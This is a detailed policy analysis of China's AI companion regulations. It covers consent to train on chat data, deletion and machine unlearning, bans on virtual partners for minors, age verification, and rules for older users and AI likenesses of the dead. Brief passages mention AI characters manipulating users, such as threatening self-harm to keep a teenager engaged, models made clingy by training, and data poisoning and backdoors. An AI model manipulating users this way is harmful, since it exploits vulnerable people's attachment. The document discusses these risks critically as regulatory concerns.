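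The law has long required separate consent for *sensitive* personal information, which is information that could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property if leaked or misused. The law's examples include biometric and health data, religious beliefs, financial accounts, a person's movements and all personal information about children under 14. Talk about sex is not on the list, but the general definition would probably cover most of it.

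Article 15 of the draft went much further, requiring separate consent before a provider trained a model on any interaction data, sensitive or not. It made no exception for anonymised chats, which the Personal Information Protection Law does not treat as personal information.

### Why developers feared losing the data

The draft would have reversed the industry's usual practice. A Chinese national standard on generative AI safety took effect in November 2025 and was translated into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It requires providers that collect what users type for training to tell them so prominently and give them a convenient way to opt out, such as a setting no more than four clicks from the main screen. According to Geopolitechs, nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China follow this model, with training on by default.

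Defaults matter because many people never change them. If only one user in ten changed the setting, an app with a million users could train on 900,000 people's chats under an opt-out rule and 100,000 people's under an opt-in rule. Geopolitechs thought the draft would make chat data for training "almost impossible to obtain".

Real conversations show developers where a model fails. When a user rephrases her question, asks for another answer or gives up, the developer learns that the reply was bad without paying a reviewer. But users who agree to training might differ from those who refuse. If users with painful or embarrassing chats mostly refused, the model would learn mainly from cheerful conversations and might respond worse to people in distress.

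But the same records also show which replies keep lonely people talking, and a company that trains on them carelessly can make its model clingy. Losing some of this data could have been good for users, even if it made the models less capable.

Companies could also have worked around the rule. The draft restricted model training but not every kind of product improvement, so a provider could still have counted how often users rejected a character's replies and rewritten the character's instructions. It could also have trained on synthetic conversations written by an AI system. If that system worked from real chats, however, regulators would have had to decide whether this still counted as training on user data.

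Singer and Sheehan singled out the clause as especially likely to be softened or removed, and it was softened. Article 16 of the final measures requires separate consent only when a provider trains on interaction data that is the user's sensitive personal information.

The clause therefore adds little new legal force. The Personal Information Protection Law already required separate consent for sensitive information, and the generative AI standard already required it for training on such information. But the standard is voluntary, while the final measures are binding and name companion services directly, so a provider can no longer plausibly claim to have overlooked the requirement.

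Lawyers describe the new rule somewhat differently. Latham & Watkins limits it to sensitive information, as City-Yuwa's translation does. 段 and colleagues write more broadly that using data to train human-like models requires separate consent, and warn that companies may need to change their opt-out systems. The narrower reading fits the text better, but a cautious company could still ask all users for separate consent.

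### Three messages under both texts

The table shows when a provider would need separate consent to train on three messages from an adult.

| Message | Draft Article 15 | Final Article 16 |
|---|---|---|
| "What can I cook with eggs and tomatoes?" | Needed | Not needed |
| "My sister called me a failure and I never want to see her again." | Needed | Probably not needed |
| "I've doubled my antidepressants and I still can't sleep." | Needed | Needed |

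Where the final measures do not require separate consent, the generative AI standard still calls for a way to opt out, and for ordinary consent if the message contains personal information.

Small changes could move the first two messages into the sensitive category. The recipe question becomes health information if the user mentions her diabetes, and it may reveal her religion if she asks what to eat after a day's fasting in Ramadan. The message about the quarrel probably becomes sensitive if she says it began when she told her sister she was gay. Messages can also reveal more together than separately. Forty messages about sleep, appetite and hopelessness come close to a medical history, though nobody could diagnose depression from one complaint about sleep.

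Suppose the woman writes that her sister has stopped taking lithium. Article 16 protects the user's sensitive information but not her sister's. The generative AI standard calls for separate consent from each person whose sensitive information appears in the training data, including the sister. She may never have heard of the app, and the provider has no obvious way to ask her. The safest course is to remove what the user wrote about her or leave the whole message out of training.

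### Who sorts the messages

The draft treated all messages alike, so providers did not have to sort them for training. The final measures do not specify who should sort them or how, which leaves the decision to the provider. Employees cannot read millions of chats, and users would soon tire of labelling their own, so software will probably do most of the sorting. It would have to analyse private conversations to identify those that deserve more privacy. The narrower final rule could therefore lead companies to inspect more chats than the draft's broad rule would have.

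The software will also make mistakes. Suppose a provider wants to train on a million messages, 5% of them sensitive, from users who have not given separate consent. Its software catches 95% of the sensitive messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The provider would then train on 905,000 messages, including 2,500 sensitive ones.

To check that users have authorised training on what they typed, the generative AI standard recommends sampling at least 10% of the data or at least 1,000 items. Every sampled item should have a record of authorisation. If an inspector used the same method to check for separate consent, a random sample of 1,000 would contain at least one of the 2,500 sensitive messages about 94% of the time. The provider would fail if the inspector recognised just one. To have a 50% chance of passing, the provider would need software that caught nearly 99% of sensitive messages.

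False alarms do much less damage here than in suicide detection, because the provider only loses some training data. It can therefore set the software to flag anything doubtful. But a companion company will be tempted to flag less, since intimate conversations are probably the ones it most wants to train on.

A provider could avoid sorting altogether by asking every user for separate consent and training only on the chats of those who agree. It would then be following the draft's rule voluntarily and would lose data, as developers feared. It would still need to deal with sensitive information about other people, such as the sister.

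Privacy policies should state which approach a company has taken, but their promises can be very general. *Doubao expands behavioral data collection and establishes minimum age* (Hu, 2024) records that Doubao extended its policy in March 2024 to cover the content of users' dialogues. Doubao also promised to keep personal information only as long as necessary to provide its services. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026), which covers a general assistant, took effect on 4 August 2026, less than three weeks after the final measures. It opens by promising to comply strictly with the Personal Information Protection Law. The woman could not learn from either promise whether her quarrel could end up in a training set. She would need a policy that states which chats the company trains on, whether training is on by default and what happens when a user deletes something.

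### What deleting a chat leaves behind

Article 14 of the draft gave users an option to delete their chat records and other interaction data, and let guardians request the same for a child. Article 16 of the final measures keeps the user's option and adds one to copy the data. The Personal Information Protection Law already gave people a right to copies of their personal information, but providers must now offer the option as part of the service. Copying matters most when an app is about to close, because a user can save years of conversation. She cannot take the model behind her companion, however, and another app's version of him may sound unfamiliar.

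Deleting a message may not remove everything the provider learned from it. The app might have saved a note that the user has a difficult sister, and her AI companion could mention it a week after she deleted the messages about their quarrel. Such a note should count as interaction data because it comes from her conversations, but neither the draft nor the final text mentions notes of this kind. The provider may also have backups, and the Cybersecurity Law requires it to keep network logs for at least six months.

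Deletion becomes much harder once a company has trained a model on the message. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside the model so that it gets better at predicting text. Models "do not store text like a database", according to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, so an engineer cannot find an entry for the quarrel and erase it. The message can still cause harm, because models sometimes memorise and repeat passages from their training data, especially passages that appeared many times.

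Machine unlearning means removing the effect of particular data from a trained model. The surest method is to delete a message from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. This is far too expensive to do for every deletion request, but a provider can keep a list of deleted chats and leave them out when it trains the next version. The old model would still reflect those chats until the company retired it.

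Dividing the data before training reduces the computation needed to remove a chat. A provider could split its chats into 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. If a user then deletes one chat, the provider has to retrain only one of the 20 models. But 20 deletions spread at random would affect about 13 of the models on average, so the method soon stops saving computation in an app with many users. Splitting the data can also make the combined system less capable, because each model learns from less of it.

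Engineers can instead train the finished model briefly on top of its original training to make it less likely to reproduce the unwanted text. This is quick, but proving that it worked is hard. A model that no longer repeats a fact when asked directly may still state it in answer to a different question, and further training can sometimes bring it back. Too much unlearning can also make the model less accurate on related subjects.

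The generative AI standard mentions machine unlearning only as a way to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and not as a way to meet users' deletion requests. Under the CAC's separate draft on digital humans, 段 and colleagues explain, a provider has to cancel a person's digital double if the person withdraws consent to the use of their data. Neither version of the companion rules specifies what should happen to a model when a user withdraws consent to training.

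Under the Personal Information Protection Law, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, so a provider could argue that it trained the model legally and may keep using it. But the law requires companies to delete personal information after someone withdraws consent. If deletion is technically difficult, they must stop doing anything with the information except storing and protecting it. A user could argue that a model that can still repeat her message contains her information, and that the provider uses that information whenever it runs the model. Her argument is much weaker if nobody can get the message out of the model.

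For this reason, asking users for consent before training protects them better than letting them delete their chat records afterwards. The final measures keep the deletion option but require consent for far fewer messages. Providers could reduce the problem by storing information about each user in a separate file instead of training a shared model on it. The companion could still refer to the quarrel in later chats, until the file was deleted.

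### Values in the training data

Article 10 of the draft also regulated the rest of a model's training data. Providers had to clean and label the data, make it more diverse, check it regularly, protect it from leaks and tampering, and assess the safety of any synthetic data. Data poisoning, a form of tampering, is a particular risk for a company that trains on chats, because hostile users can type messages designed to corrupt the model.

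One unusual requirement was that datasets had to match core socialist values and reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture". Geopolitechs thought turning this into practical compliance measures would be a major challenge. Compliance with socialist values is easier to check because the generative AI standard lists eight kinds of content that violate them, including incitement to subvert the state, promotion of ethnic hatred, obscenity and harmful false information. A company can search its data for these and remove them.

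The traditional culture requirement is harder because the draft required training data to include something rather than exclude it. The CAC did not specify whether every dataset had to reflect traditional culture or only the collection as a whole, or how much would be enough. If every dataset had to, a set of programming exercises would fail, and so would most people's chats with a virtual boyfriend. The generative AI standard does include test questions about Chinese culture, but they check whether a model refuses questions it should answer, not how much culture is in its training data.

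Article 11 of the final measures drops the draft's cultural requirement, keeps the one on socialist values, and adds that the data must comply with the law. It also no longer requires sources to be "traceable", though they must still be lawful. Dropping traceability probably changes little for companies that follow the generative AI standard, which still calls for records of where training data came from.

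The content rules also apply to users' chats, regardless of what the users have agreed to. Under the standard, a provider must filter all its training data and cannot use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". The police sample of Alien Chat's conversations was far over that limit. If an inspector treated an app's chat records as a single source and a similar share were obscene, the provider could not train on any of the app's chats.

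The filters also screen for political content. A related standard covers the data used to train and fine-tune models. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* is an English version of the draft, and CSET notes that the standard's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. If a user complains to her AI companion about the Party, the provider's filter could therefore scan her words and exclude them from training, even if she has given separate consent.

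## Rules for users under 18

The draft let parents decide whether a child could have an AI companion. The final measures narrow that choice by banning providers from offering a virtual partner or relative to anyone under 18, even if the parents approve.

### What the draft required

Article 12 of the draft required providers to build a minor mode, a version of the service with safety settings for younger users. In the CAC's Chinese text, these settings were a switch into the mode, regular "reality reminders" and time limits. The CAC did not specify what a reality reminder should contain or how long a child could talk, although China sets exact hours for children's online games.

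A provider that offered emotional companionship to a minor also needed a guardian's explicit consent. It had to let the guardian receive real-time safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters, limit time and prevent spending. The draft did not limit how detailed the summary could be, so a provider could make it as revealing as a transcript.

Providers also had to be able to identify minors while protecting privacy. If a user appeared to be under 18, the provider had to switch the account to minor mode and offer a way to appeal. An adult mistaken for a minor would therefore lose features before she could prove her age.

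A provider also needed a guardian's separate consent before giving a third party any data it had collected in minor mode. Every year, it had to audit whether it was handling minors' personal information lawfully, or hire a specialist to do the audit.

### What the final measures changed

| Subject | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual partner or relative | Guardian's consent | Banned for under-18s |
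| Other companions | Guardian's consent for under-18s | Guardian's consent for under-14s |
| Guardian's controls | Alerts, summaries, blocking characters, time limits, preventing spending | The same, but time limits appear only as a setting in minor mode |
| Switching to minor mode | Suspected minors | Identified minors, unless the provider takes other measures under state rules |
| Deleting a minor's chats | User or guardian | User; guardian not mentioned |
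| Giving a minor's data to others | Guardian's separate consent as well | No extra rule for minors |
| Audit of minors' data | Every year | As state rules require |
| Content harmful to minors | No separate ban | Banned |

The CAC may have given up on parental consent for virtual partners because consent is easy to fake, since a child with her mother's phone can approve her own request. Official concern about harm explains why the CAC wanted to protect minors, but not why it made this change.

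The ban made the rules stricter, but the final measures also relaxed the consent requirement. Under the draft, a 15-year-old needed a guardian's consent to use any emotional companion. Under Article 14 of the final measures, a 15-year-old can use a companion that is neither a partner nor a relative without consent, because the requirement stops at age 14.

In City-Yuwa's translation, the ban for under-18s covers virtual relatives, virtual partners and similar "virtual intimate relationships". A virtual friend is probably allowed, since both examples involve family or romance, but a cautious provider could read the phrase more broadly. GDN Online reported that the CAC's separate draft on digital humans contains the same ban.

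Article 14's ban on virtual relatives makes no exception for well-meaning parents, such as a father who works in another city, even though Article 6 encourages the use of human-like AI in childcare. In a December 2025 report on parents who use AI to keep children occupied, the state broadcaster CCTV described apps that clone a parent's voice and manner to create an "emotional stand-in" that talks with the child. An app that only read bedtime stories in a parent's voice would probably be acceptable, because it would not simulate a relationship with the child.

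Article 8 also bans content for minors that may cause extreme emotions, encourage bad habits or lead them to copy unsafe behaviour. China Daily's *New rules on AI set to protect minors* (2026) presented this ban as a central part of the new rules. The word "may" makes it much easier to apply than the ban on manipulation, because an inspector does not have to prove that anyone was harmed. A provider would probably break this rule if its AI character threatened to kill itself to stop a 15-year-old from leaving, but the same threat to an adult is harder to punish under the final text.

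The wording is also broad enough that it could restrict harmless content, such as a ghost story that might badly frighten a nine-year-old or a tragedy that might make a 17-year-old cry. The measures call for protection suited to different age groups only in the paragraph on minor mode and guardians' controls. A provider that applied one content filter to every minor would have to either let through stories that frighten young children or block stories suitable for older teenagers.

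### A 16-year-old with an AI boyfriend

Lin, an imaginary 16-year-old, has talked to the same AI boyfriend every evening for two years. The draft made no exception for existing relationships, so the provider would have had to ask her parents for consent. Her parents would have learned about the relationship from this request. If they had agreed, they would have received alerts and summaries, and could still have blocked the chatbot later.

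The draft required a guardian's explicit consent before a provider could offer a 16-year-old a companionship service, but it required *separate* consent only for giving her data to someone else. Geopolitechs overstated this a little when it read the draft as requiring separate consent from both her and her guardian to collect her data in minor mode. The provider would still have had to deal with a user and a guardian who might disagree.

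The final measures required the provider to withdraw Lin's virtual boyfriend on 15 July 2026, even if her parents thought he was good for her. The provider can offer her a virtual friend without asking them. It might keep the boyfriend's name, voice and memories and call him a friend, but the new label should make no difference if he still courts her. If he stops, the provider has a reasonable case that he is now a friend, although Lin may still think of him as her boyfriend.

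Neither the draft nor the final measures set out how to end a minor's relationship with a virtual partner. Article 20 of the final measures requires advance notice when a provider stops a service, but removing one character from one girl's account may not count as stopping a service. Keeping Lin for two weeks so that she can say goodbye would be kinder than deleting him overnight, but the provider would be offering a banned service during that time. It could instead remove him at once, let her copy the chats and put her in touch with a counsellor. She may have a virtual partner again when she turns 18, but the provider does not have to keep Lin for her.

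### When her parents want the chats deleted

Article 14 of the draft let guardians ask a provider to delete a minor's chat history, with no waiting period and no requirement to tell the child. Geopolitechs gave the hypothetical example of a parent who decides that a 16-year-old is "addicted to AI" and emails the platform asking it to erase years of conversation with a companion that may have been the teenager's only outlet for stress. The draft did not specify what the provider should do if the minor objected.

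The final measures give only users the option to delete their data, but parents may not have lost this power. China's Law on the Protection of Minors already allows parents to ask a company to delete a child's personal information. However, the Personal Information Protection Law requires parental consent only for children under 14, and so treats older teenagers as able to make decisions about their data. If a parent requests deletion and a teenager aged 14 or over objects, the provider still has no clear rule to follow.

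Her parents have good reasons to want some control. Sun Hongyan, who led the 2025 survey of Chinese pupils, told CCTV that the laws on protecting minors and on family education give parents responsibility when a child becomes addicted to the internet. Parents can hardly carry out that duty if they know nothing about what their child does online.

But deleting old chats does little to reduce dependence. Blocking the character or limiting Lin's time affects her future use, and her parents can reverse either decision. Deletion is permanent and may destroy records she needs. If she had told her AI companion that a relative was hurting her, the chats could be evidence, and that relative might be the person asking to delete them.

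The case for deletion is stronger when a young child has typed in the family's address, or when the parents do not trust the company with the records. For a 16-year-old, a provider could lock the disputed chats so that neither the teenager nor the parents could open or erase them until someone had heard both sides. That would be slow and cost money, but it would keep the chats from being permanently lost.

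Letting parents read the chats raises a similar conflict. *从限制到调控* (Liu Xiaochun, 2025) proposes giving parents fairly abstract AI-generated reports instead of the raw conversations. The level of abstraction matters, because a report that Lin chatted for nine hours this week, mostly after midnight, would give her parents a reason to talk to her about sleep, while one that listed her main topic as "parents' divorce" would reveal what she was trying to tell someone else. It would be sensible to show her parents her time and spending routinely, but to reveal what she said only when her safety was at stake.

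### How an app can tell who is under 18

Article 12 of the final measures requires providers to ask for a user's age, but a child can enter a false age. Article 14 therefore requires "effective measures" to identify minors. The main options are identity records, face checks and inference from behaviour.

Identity records don't reliably show who is a minor, though they look like the easiest option in China, where online services verify users' real identities. Liu explains that strict checks against an ID number apply mainly to games and payments. Most other services rely on a phone number, which often belongs to a parent. Even an ID number proves only its owner's age, not the user's. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) points out that minors can register with an adult's ID or phone number.

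Just Security found that the 15 July 2026 privacy policy of Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app, said only that the platform "may" require age verification. Minor mode came on if users identified themselves as underage, or if they or a guardian chose it. Several other apps were stricter and began asking for ID as users arrived from Doubao and Qwen, according to Sixth Tone.

A face check can catch a child who has borrowed her father's number, either by comparing her face with his ID photo or by estimating her age. But when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested age-estimation software in 2024, even the best result on a set of visa photos was off by about three years on average. An error of that size can easily make the software mistake a 16-year-old for a 19-year-old.

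Age estimation is especially unsuited to companion apps because their core users are women between 16 and 25, and the legal line of 18 falls within that range. A provider could demand an ID document from everyone who looks younger than 21. This would catch more minors, but many young adults would have to attach their legal identity to an account full of romantic conversations. Liu notes that even in gaming, face checks are not widely used because of fears about leaks.

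The third method infers age from what users write and when they are online. OpenAI already does this outside China. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it automatically places users in a teen version if its system estimates that they are under 18. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky support separate versions for minors but want evidence that OpenAI's safety commitments work.

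Consider a hypothetical app with a million users, 150,000 of them minors. If its software identifies 90% of the minors but misclassifies 5% of the adults, it will switch 177,500 accounts to minor mode, almost a quarter of them belonging to adults. The other 15,000 minors will keep the adult version and could still talk to a virtual partner. The provider can adjust the software to reduce either error, but this usually increases the other.

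The final measures seem to give providers more leeway than the draft did when they fail to recognize a minor. The draft required providers to switch suspected minors to minor mode, while Article 14 applies to users they have identified as minors. Article 14 also lets providers take other measures under state rules instead, an option Latham & Watkins leave out when they write that identified minors may use only minor mode. However, the ban on virtual partners applies even to minors a provider has not identified, so waiting for certainty would be risky.

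Inferring users' ages also raises a legal problem, which Liu describes as a dilemma. A company needs a guardian's consent to analyse a young child's data, but it does not know which users are children until it has analysed the data. She proposes an exception to the consent rule for data that a company uses only to identify and protect minors. This would solve the company's problem, but it would also allow software to examine everyone's private chats to look for children. An outside age-checking service would be less intrusive if it reported to the app only whether a user was over 18, but it would not detect a child using an adult's phone after the check.

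### What the surveys show

The main Chinese evidence on minors and AI is still the 2025 survey in which about a fifth of pupils wanted to talk only to AI. CCTV reported other results that fit the case for regulation. More than a fifth of pupils wanted to rely on AI instead of thinking for themselves, and a similar share felt anxious because they used it too much. Only a little over 30% of families had rules for using AI. But more than 60% of pupils believed AI had made them more interested in learning.

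The survey asked about AI in general, so it supports concern about dependence much better than it supports the ban in Article 14. A pupil who preferred AI to people might have been confiding in an ordinary chatbot, which the measures still allow, rather than one playing a partner or relative.

Estimates of how many minors use AI vary widely. In that survey, 61.7% of pupils used AI. 方, 吴 and 杨 (2026), researchers at Beijing Normal University, put the share of minors who interact with AI or virtual assistants at 25.3%. The gap probably reflects differences in questions and dates more than disagreement about children's behaviour. Younger children may also use AI without opening an app. Sixth Tone's *Over 20% of Children in China’s Cities Use AI Devices, Report Finds* describes a national survey that included toys and smartwatches with built-in chatbots.

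American surveys have similar problems. The Reporter for Kids' *Teens are increasingly turning to AI companions* describes a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families. About three in four had used AI companions, and one in five spent at least as much time with them as with real friends. But in a Pew survey of 1,458 teenagers of the same ages, only 64% had used *any* AI chatbot, according to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*. Companion users cannot outnumber chatbot users, so the surveys must have counted different things or reached different teenagers.

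For its 2026 survey, Common Sense Media asked 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 about AI of all kinds. Local News Matters reported that about a quarter used it daily. Many of these daily users thought going without it would be hard, which Zimmermann treats as a possible sign of dependence in *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency*. It may be one, but a pupil who uses AI for all her homework would also find it hard to go without.

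Other surveys suggest what young people might lose. Vilcarino (2026), in *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics*, reports that many turn to chatbots after confusing or harmful experiences online, some of them sexual. Just Security cites a study in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those who had, 91.7% found it helpful, though this doesn't show that their mental health improved, and some of them were adults. Still, an app that removed every sympathetic character from its minor mode would take away a place where some children ask for help.

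None of these surveys compares teenagers who have a virtual partner with similar teenagers who do not. The best argument for treating companion apps differently from general chatbots is that they did far worse in tests with simulated suicidal users, one of them a teenage girl. But those tests measured safety in a crisis, and it would still be illegal to offer a 17-year-old a romantic character that handled crises well.

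### Would a ban send teenagers elsewhere?

Critics of strict limits argue that teenagers will get around them. Liu, writing before the CAC published its draft, says children dislike the restrictions of minor modes on Chinese platforms and open new accounts as adults, while many parents never turn the mode on. In her account, platforms then have little reason to make the mode attractive, so more children leave it. She would prefer protection that adapts to each child over a separate, restricted version for all children.

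ByteDance's Maoxiang seems to be repeating this pattern. According to a Beijing Daily investigation cited by Just Security, its minor mode offers only four characters: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a tutor in classical Chinese. A 16-year-old who has lost her AI boyfriend is unlikely to keep using the app for tutoring. Article 14 did not require ByteDance to restrict the mode this much, since it allows characters such as friends and fictional adventurers.

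The biggest platforms closed their character features, but smaller apps kept running, so a minor could easily switch to one. Just Security warns that if users move to these apps, regulators will again be reacting after harm has occurred. Phoebe Zhang (2026) makes a related objection about users of all ages in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*. She thinks people who seek comfort from AI will still be lonely after losing a companion, so policymakers should look for ways to support them.

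The reply is that a ban can work without stopping everyone. Some teenagers won't bother to find another app, and others will never start if the popular ones don't offer virtual partners. If a quarter of the teenagers affected move to other apps, the ban would increase total harm only if those apps were more than four times as harmful per user. If half move, the threshold falls to twice as harmful. This calculation leaves out the comfort lost by teenagers who don't move. Lin would count that loss, while supporters of the ban tend to treat it as zero.

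Nobody has published the share of users who moved, or compared the apps they left with the ones they joined. Some apps introduced ID checks when the new users arrived, which weakens the critics' case a little, provided those apps also block borrowed IDs. Providers could weaken it further by adding characters to minor mode that teenagers would want to talk to.

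## Rules for older users

The draft encouraged companies to build AI companions for older people but barred those companions from playing a relative. The final measures still encourage such companions but omit the ban, so they do not stop a provider from offering a 75-year-old an AI grandson. Other laws limit the use of a real grandson's face and voice.

杨 describes the kind of use that both texts encourage. Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun, has talked to her smart speaker every day for two years and has learned to use an AI assistant on her phone. She asks whether she can eat sweet potatoes with diabetes and whether her blood pressure pills are safe with cold medicine. She can ask again when she forgets an answer without being met with impatience. Her children cannot always be with her, so having the AI makes her feel more at ease.

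Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University, sees a danger in that patience. Wang told Xinhua that children and older adults become attached to AI more easily because it is always available and compliant. But Wang gave no figures for older people, and Chen's attachment seems to do her good. A wrong answer about her pills may be a bigger risk to her than dependence.

### What the draft asked of providers

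Article 11 of the draft required providers to collect the details of a guardian or emergency contact when an older person registered, but Article 13 required them only to guide older users towards naming a contact. If a provider applied Article 11 strictly, a widow with no family could not register.

The CAC's Chinese text required a provider that found a danger to an older user's life, health or property to promptly notify the user's emergency contact and offer psychological help or a route to emergency services. For younger adults, the draft required the provider to notify a contact only after explicit talk of suicide or self-harm. For example, if a 40-year-old told her AI companion that she was about to send her savings to a stranger, the app had to calm her and point her to professional help, but if she were 70, the provider also had to notify her emergency contact.

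That extra call could stop a fraud, but relatives are not always neutral about an old person's money. A widower who wants to lend a large sum to his new partner may be making a mistake, or his son may dislike the idea because he expects to inherit the money. The draft set no minimum loss for making the call and gave the user no way to object to it.

The CAC also did not define "elderly". China's law on the rights of older people defines them as those aged 60 and over, but the CAC did not list that law among the draft's legal bases. The draft required providers to be able to identify minors, but not elderly users.

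### The ban on playing a relative

Article 13 barred services that imitated an older user's relatives or people in a "specific relationship" with the user. The CAC did not explain the second phrase, which might cover an old friend, a carer or a family doctor. It also did not specify whether the relative had to be real. Read literally, the article would have let an app play an invented grandson for a man with no children, though a regulator worried about dependence would probably have wanted to ban that too.

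The draft gives no reason for the ban, but fraud is one likely concern. 陈兵 (2026), a law professor at Nankai University, warns in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* that criminals could use digital humans to cheat older people in a new and well-hidden way, though the article describes no actual case. The ban would have done little against a criminal who clones a grandson's voice for a single phone call, because such a criminal is already breaking the law and does not need a companion app. It might have helped if the criminal tried to make the clone with a public app, since the provider would have had to refuse.

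The ban may also be meant to prevent confusion. 段 and colleagues argue that a lifelike face and voice can make users feel they are dealing with a particular person, such as a dead relative. The ban makes most sense for someone with dementia, who might believe that her son really is on the screen and might forget the notice that he is an AI soon after reading it.

The ban applied equally to a 65-year-old engineer who knows how the software works and wants to hear his late wife's voice again. He could not waive it, even with his family's approval.

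### Talking to the dead

Likenesses of the dead have become easy to build. 黄欣玥 (2026), in *AI“复活”父亲后，一对东亚父子的赛博和解*, describes how Xue Hanlin, an AI graduate student at Peking University, recreated his father, who had died of a heart attack at 43. Xue added a cloned voice and more than 3,000 messages between the two of them to a companion program he had already written for his research. The work took a little over three hours. He then didn't talk to this "father" for more than three months. When he posted a video about it, some viewers offered him tens of thousands of yuan to recreate their own relatives.

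Xue made the program for himself, so neither the draft nor the final measures would apply to it. A grandson with the same skills could build one for his grandmother at home, which limits what any ban on public services can achieve.

The third likely reason for the ban is grief, and there is a little evidence about it. *和已故的人“再说一次话”* (科技小蘑菇, 2026) describes a study at the University of Colorado Boulder with 16 bereaved people. Each told a researcher on a video call about the dead person's life, character and way of speaking, while a second researcher entered the details into a language model. The participants then spent about 20 minutes with each of two versions, one that spoke as the dead person and one that described the person from outside. Almost all preferred the first. All 16 said they would use the technology again, and nearly as many worried about its risks.

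Participants forgave the AI's factual errors but not its errors of tone. One formal phrase that a grandmother would never have used was enough to make the imitation unconvincing. This suggests that a fraudster imitating a relative may need a convincing manner more than accurate knowledge of the family, although the participants knew they were talking to an AI and were not trying to expose its mistakes.

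The study provides little evidence about the older users Article 13 was meant to protect. Its participants were between 22 and 50, each used the likeness briefly, and a facilitator stayed with them in case they became upset. The researchers were most concerned about people in acute grief who use such a system alone. They do not know whether repeated conversations help someone accept a death or delay acceptance, and they plan to study longer use with mental health experts.

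The draft's age limit would have treated people in similar situations differently. Roya News' *China moves to tighten controls as “digital deceased avatars” industry surges* (2026) describes Zhang Xinyu, a 47-year-old woman who paid an AI company to create an avatar of her father after he died of cancer. She said it lifted her mood at once after a period of grief and isolation, though some of her friends warned her about "illusory comfort". The draft would have let her use the avatar at 47, but if "elderly" means 60 and over, the provider would have had to withdraw it when she turned 60.

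### What the final measures kept

The final measures do not include the draft's ban on imitating an older user's relatives, or a reason for removing it. They ban virtual relatives only for users under 18. The table compares the draft with the final text in City-Yuwa's translation.

| Subject | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Companionship for the elderly | Encouraged once the provider has fully shown that it is safe and reliable | Encouraged "in an orderly way" |
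| Emergency contact | Required from older users and minors | Required from all users |
| When the provider must notify the contact | Danger to an older user's life, health or property | Serious financial loss, or a clear and extreme threat to life or health, for users of any age |
| Psychological help or emergency services | Provider must offer a route to them | Not mentioned for older users |
| Imitating relatives | Banned | No ban for adults |
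| Guidance and warnings | Guidance on naming a contact | Guidance on healthy use and prominent risk warnings |
| Requests for help | No separate duty | Prompt response |

Article 15 of the final measures contains the only duties specific to older users, apart from a requirement to cover their protection in security assessments. Providers must give them more guidance on using the service healthily, warn them prominently of safety risks, respond promptly to their questions and requests for help, and protect their legal rights.

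These duties are mild and rather vague. Article 15 does not define healthy use. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" might satisfy the article, but advising Chen to check with a pharmacist before mixing medicines would be more useful. It is also unclear whether her exchanges with the smart speaker are emotional enough for the article to apply.

The duty to respond to requests for help is also limited to help with using the service, such as cancelling a subscription. An older user who tells her AI companion that she has fallen and cannot get up has to rely on the crisis duties in Article 13. That article gives suicide and self-harm as examples, but a serious fall should qualify too. The draft covered such emergencies more directly.

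段 and colleagues reasonably describe the final approach as "encourage plus constrain". But they also write that the measures strictly forbid using human-like features to mislead older people, which Article 15 does not do. Older users have the same protection from manipulation as everyone else. An AI playing an older user's grandson may therefore ask about her day, but it may not use her affection to talk her into a purchase that harms her interests.

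Older people may still find it hard to get such a companion. Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao suspended their custom characters, including AI recreations of the dead, around the time the measures took effect, according to 杨.

### Whose consent a likeness needs

China's Civil Code gives people rights over their name, image and reputation, and protects their voice in a similar way. A provider therefore generally needs a grandson's consent before it copies his face or voice for his grandmother. Courts have already applied these rights to companion apps. *虚拟数字人系列之二*, by 何, 宋 and colleagues, notes that the Supreme People's Court's April 2022 model cases included one about "AI companion" software infringing a person's rights.

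The dead cannot consent to the use of their likeness, but their close relatives can seek remedies if someone uses it without permission, as Cheng (2025) explains in a study of AI "resurrection" in China. This works well against a stranger who copies a dead man's face for an advertisement, but less well when relatives disagree. If a widower wants an AI version of his wife and their daughter finds the idea unbearable, both are close relatives, and a right to object does not determine which of them should decide.

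The CAC's separate draft rules on digital humans would add to these protections. The CAC published them on 3 April 2026 and took comments until 6 May, according to CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) and Tang's *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (2026). In August 陈兵 was still urging the authorities to bring them into force. Article 7 would require a person's separate consent before anyone used their sensitive personal information to model a digital human, as 黄春林 explains in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议* (2026). The draft also regulates the use of dead people's likenesses, and fines for serious violations could reach 200,000 yuan.

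However, the draft defines a digital human as a virtual figure that simulates human appearance. A grandson's cloned voice on the phone has no appearance, so the rules would probably not cover it, even though a fraudster may need nothing more. The Civil Code and the criminal law on fraud would still apply.

The next table shows how the rules would treat four companions for a 75-year-old. The entries are interpretations.

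| Companion | Companion draft | Final measures | Consent to use the likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a living grandson | Banned | Allowed | The grandson's |
| Copy of a dead wife | Banned | Allowed | Unclear if close relatives disagree |
| Invented grandson | Possibly banned | Allowed | None needed |
| Invented friend | Probably allowed | Allowed | None needed |

The dropped ban protected older people who talk to a provider's copy of someone's face or voice, while consent rules protect the person being copied. For example, a grandson might agree to the use of his likeness because he is tired of visiting. His rights would be intact, but his grandmother might end up with fewer visits and a companion she mistakes for him.

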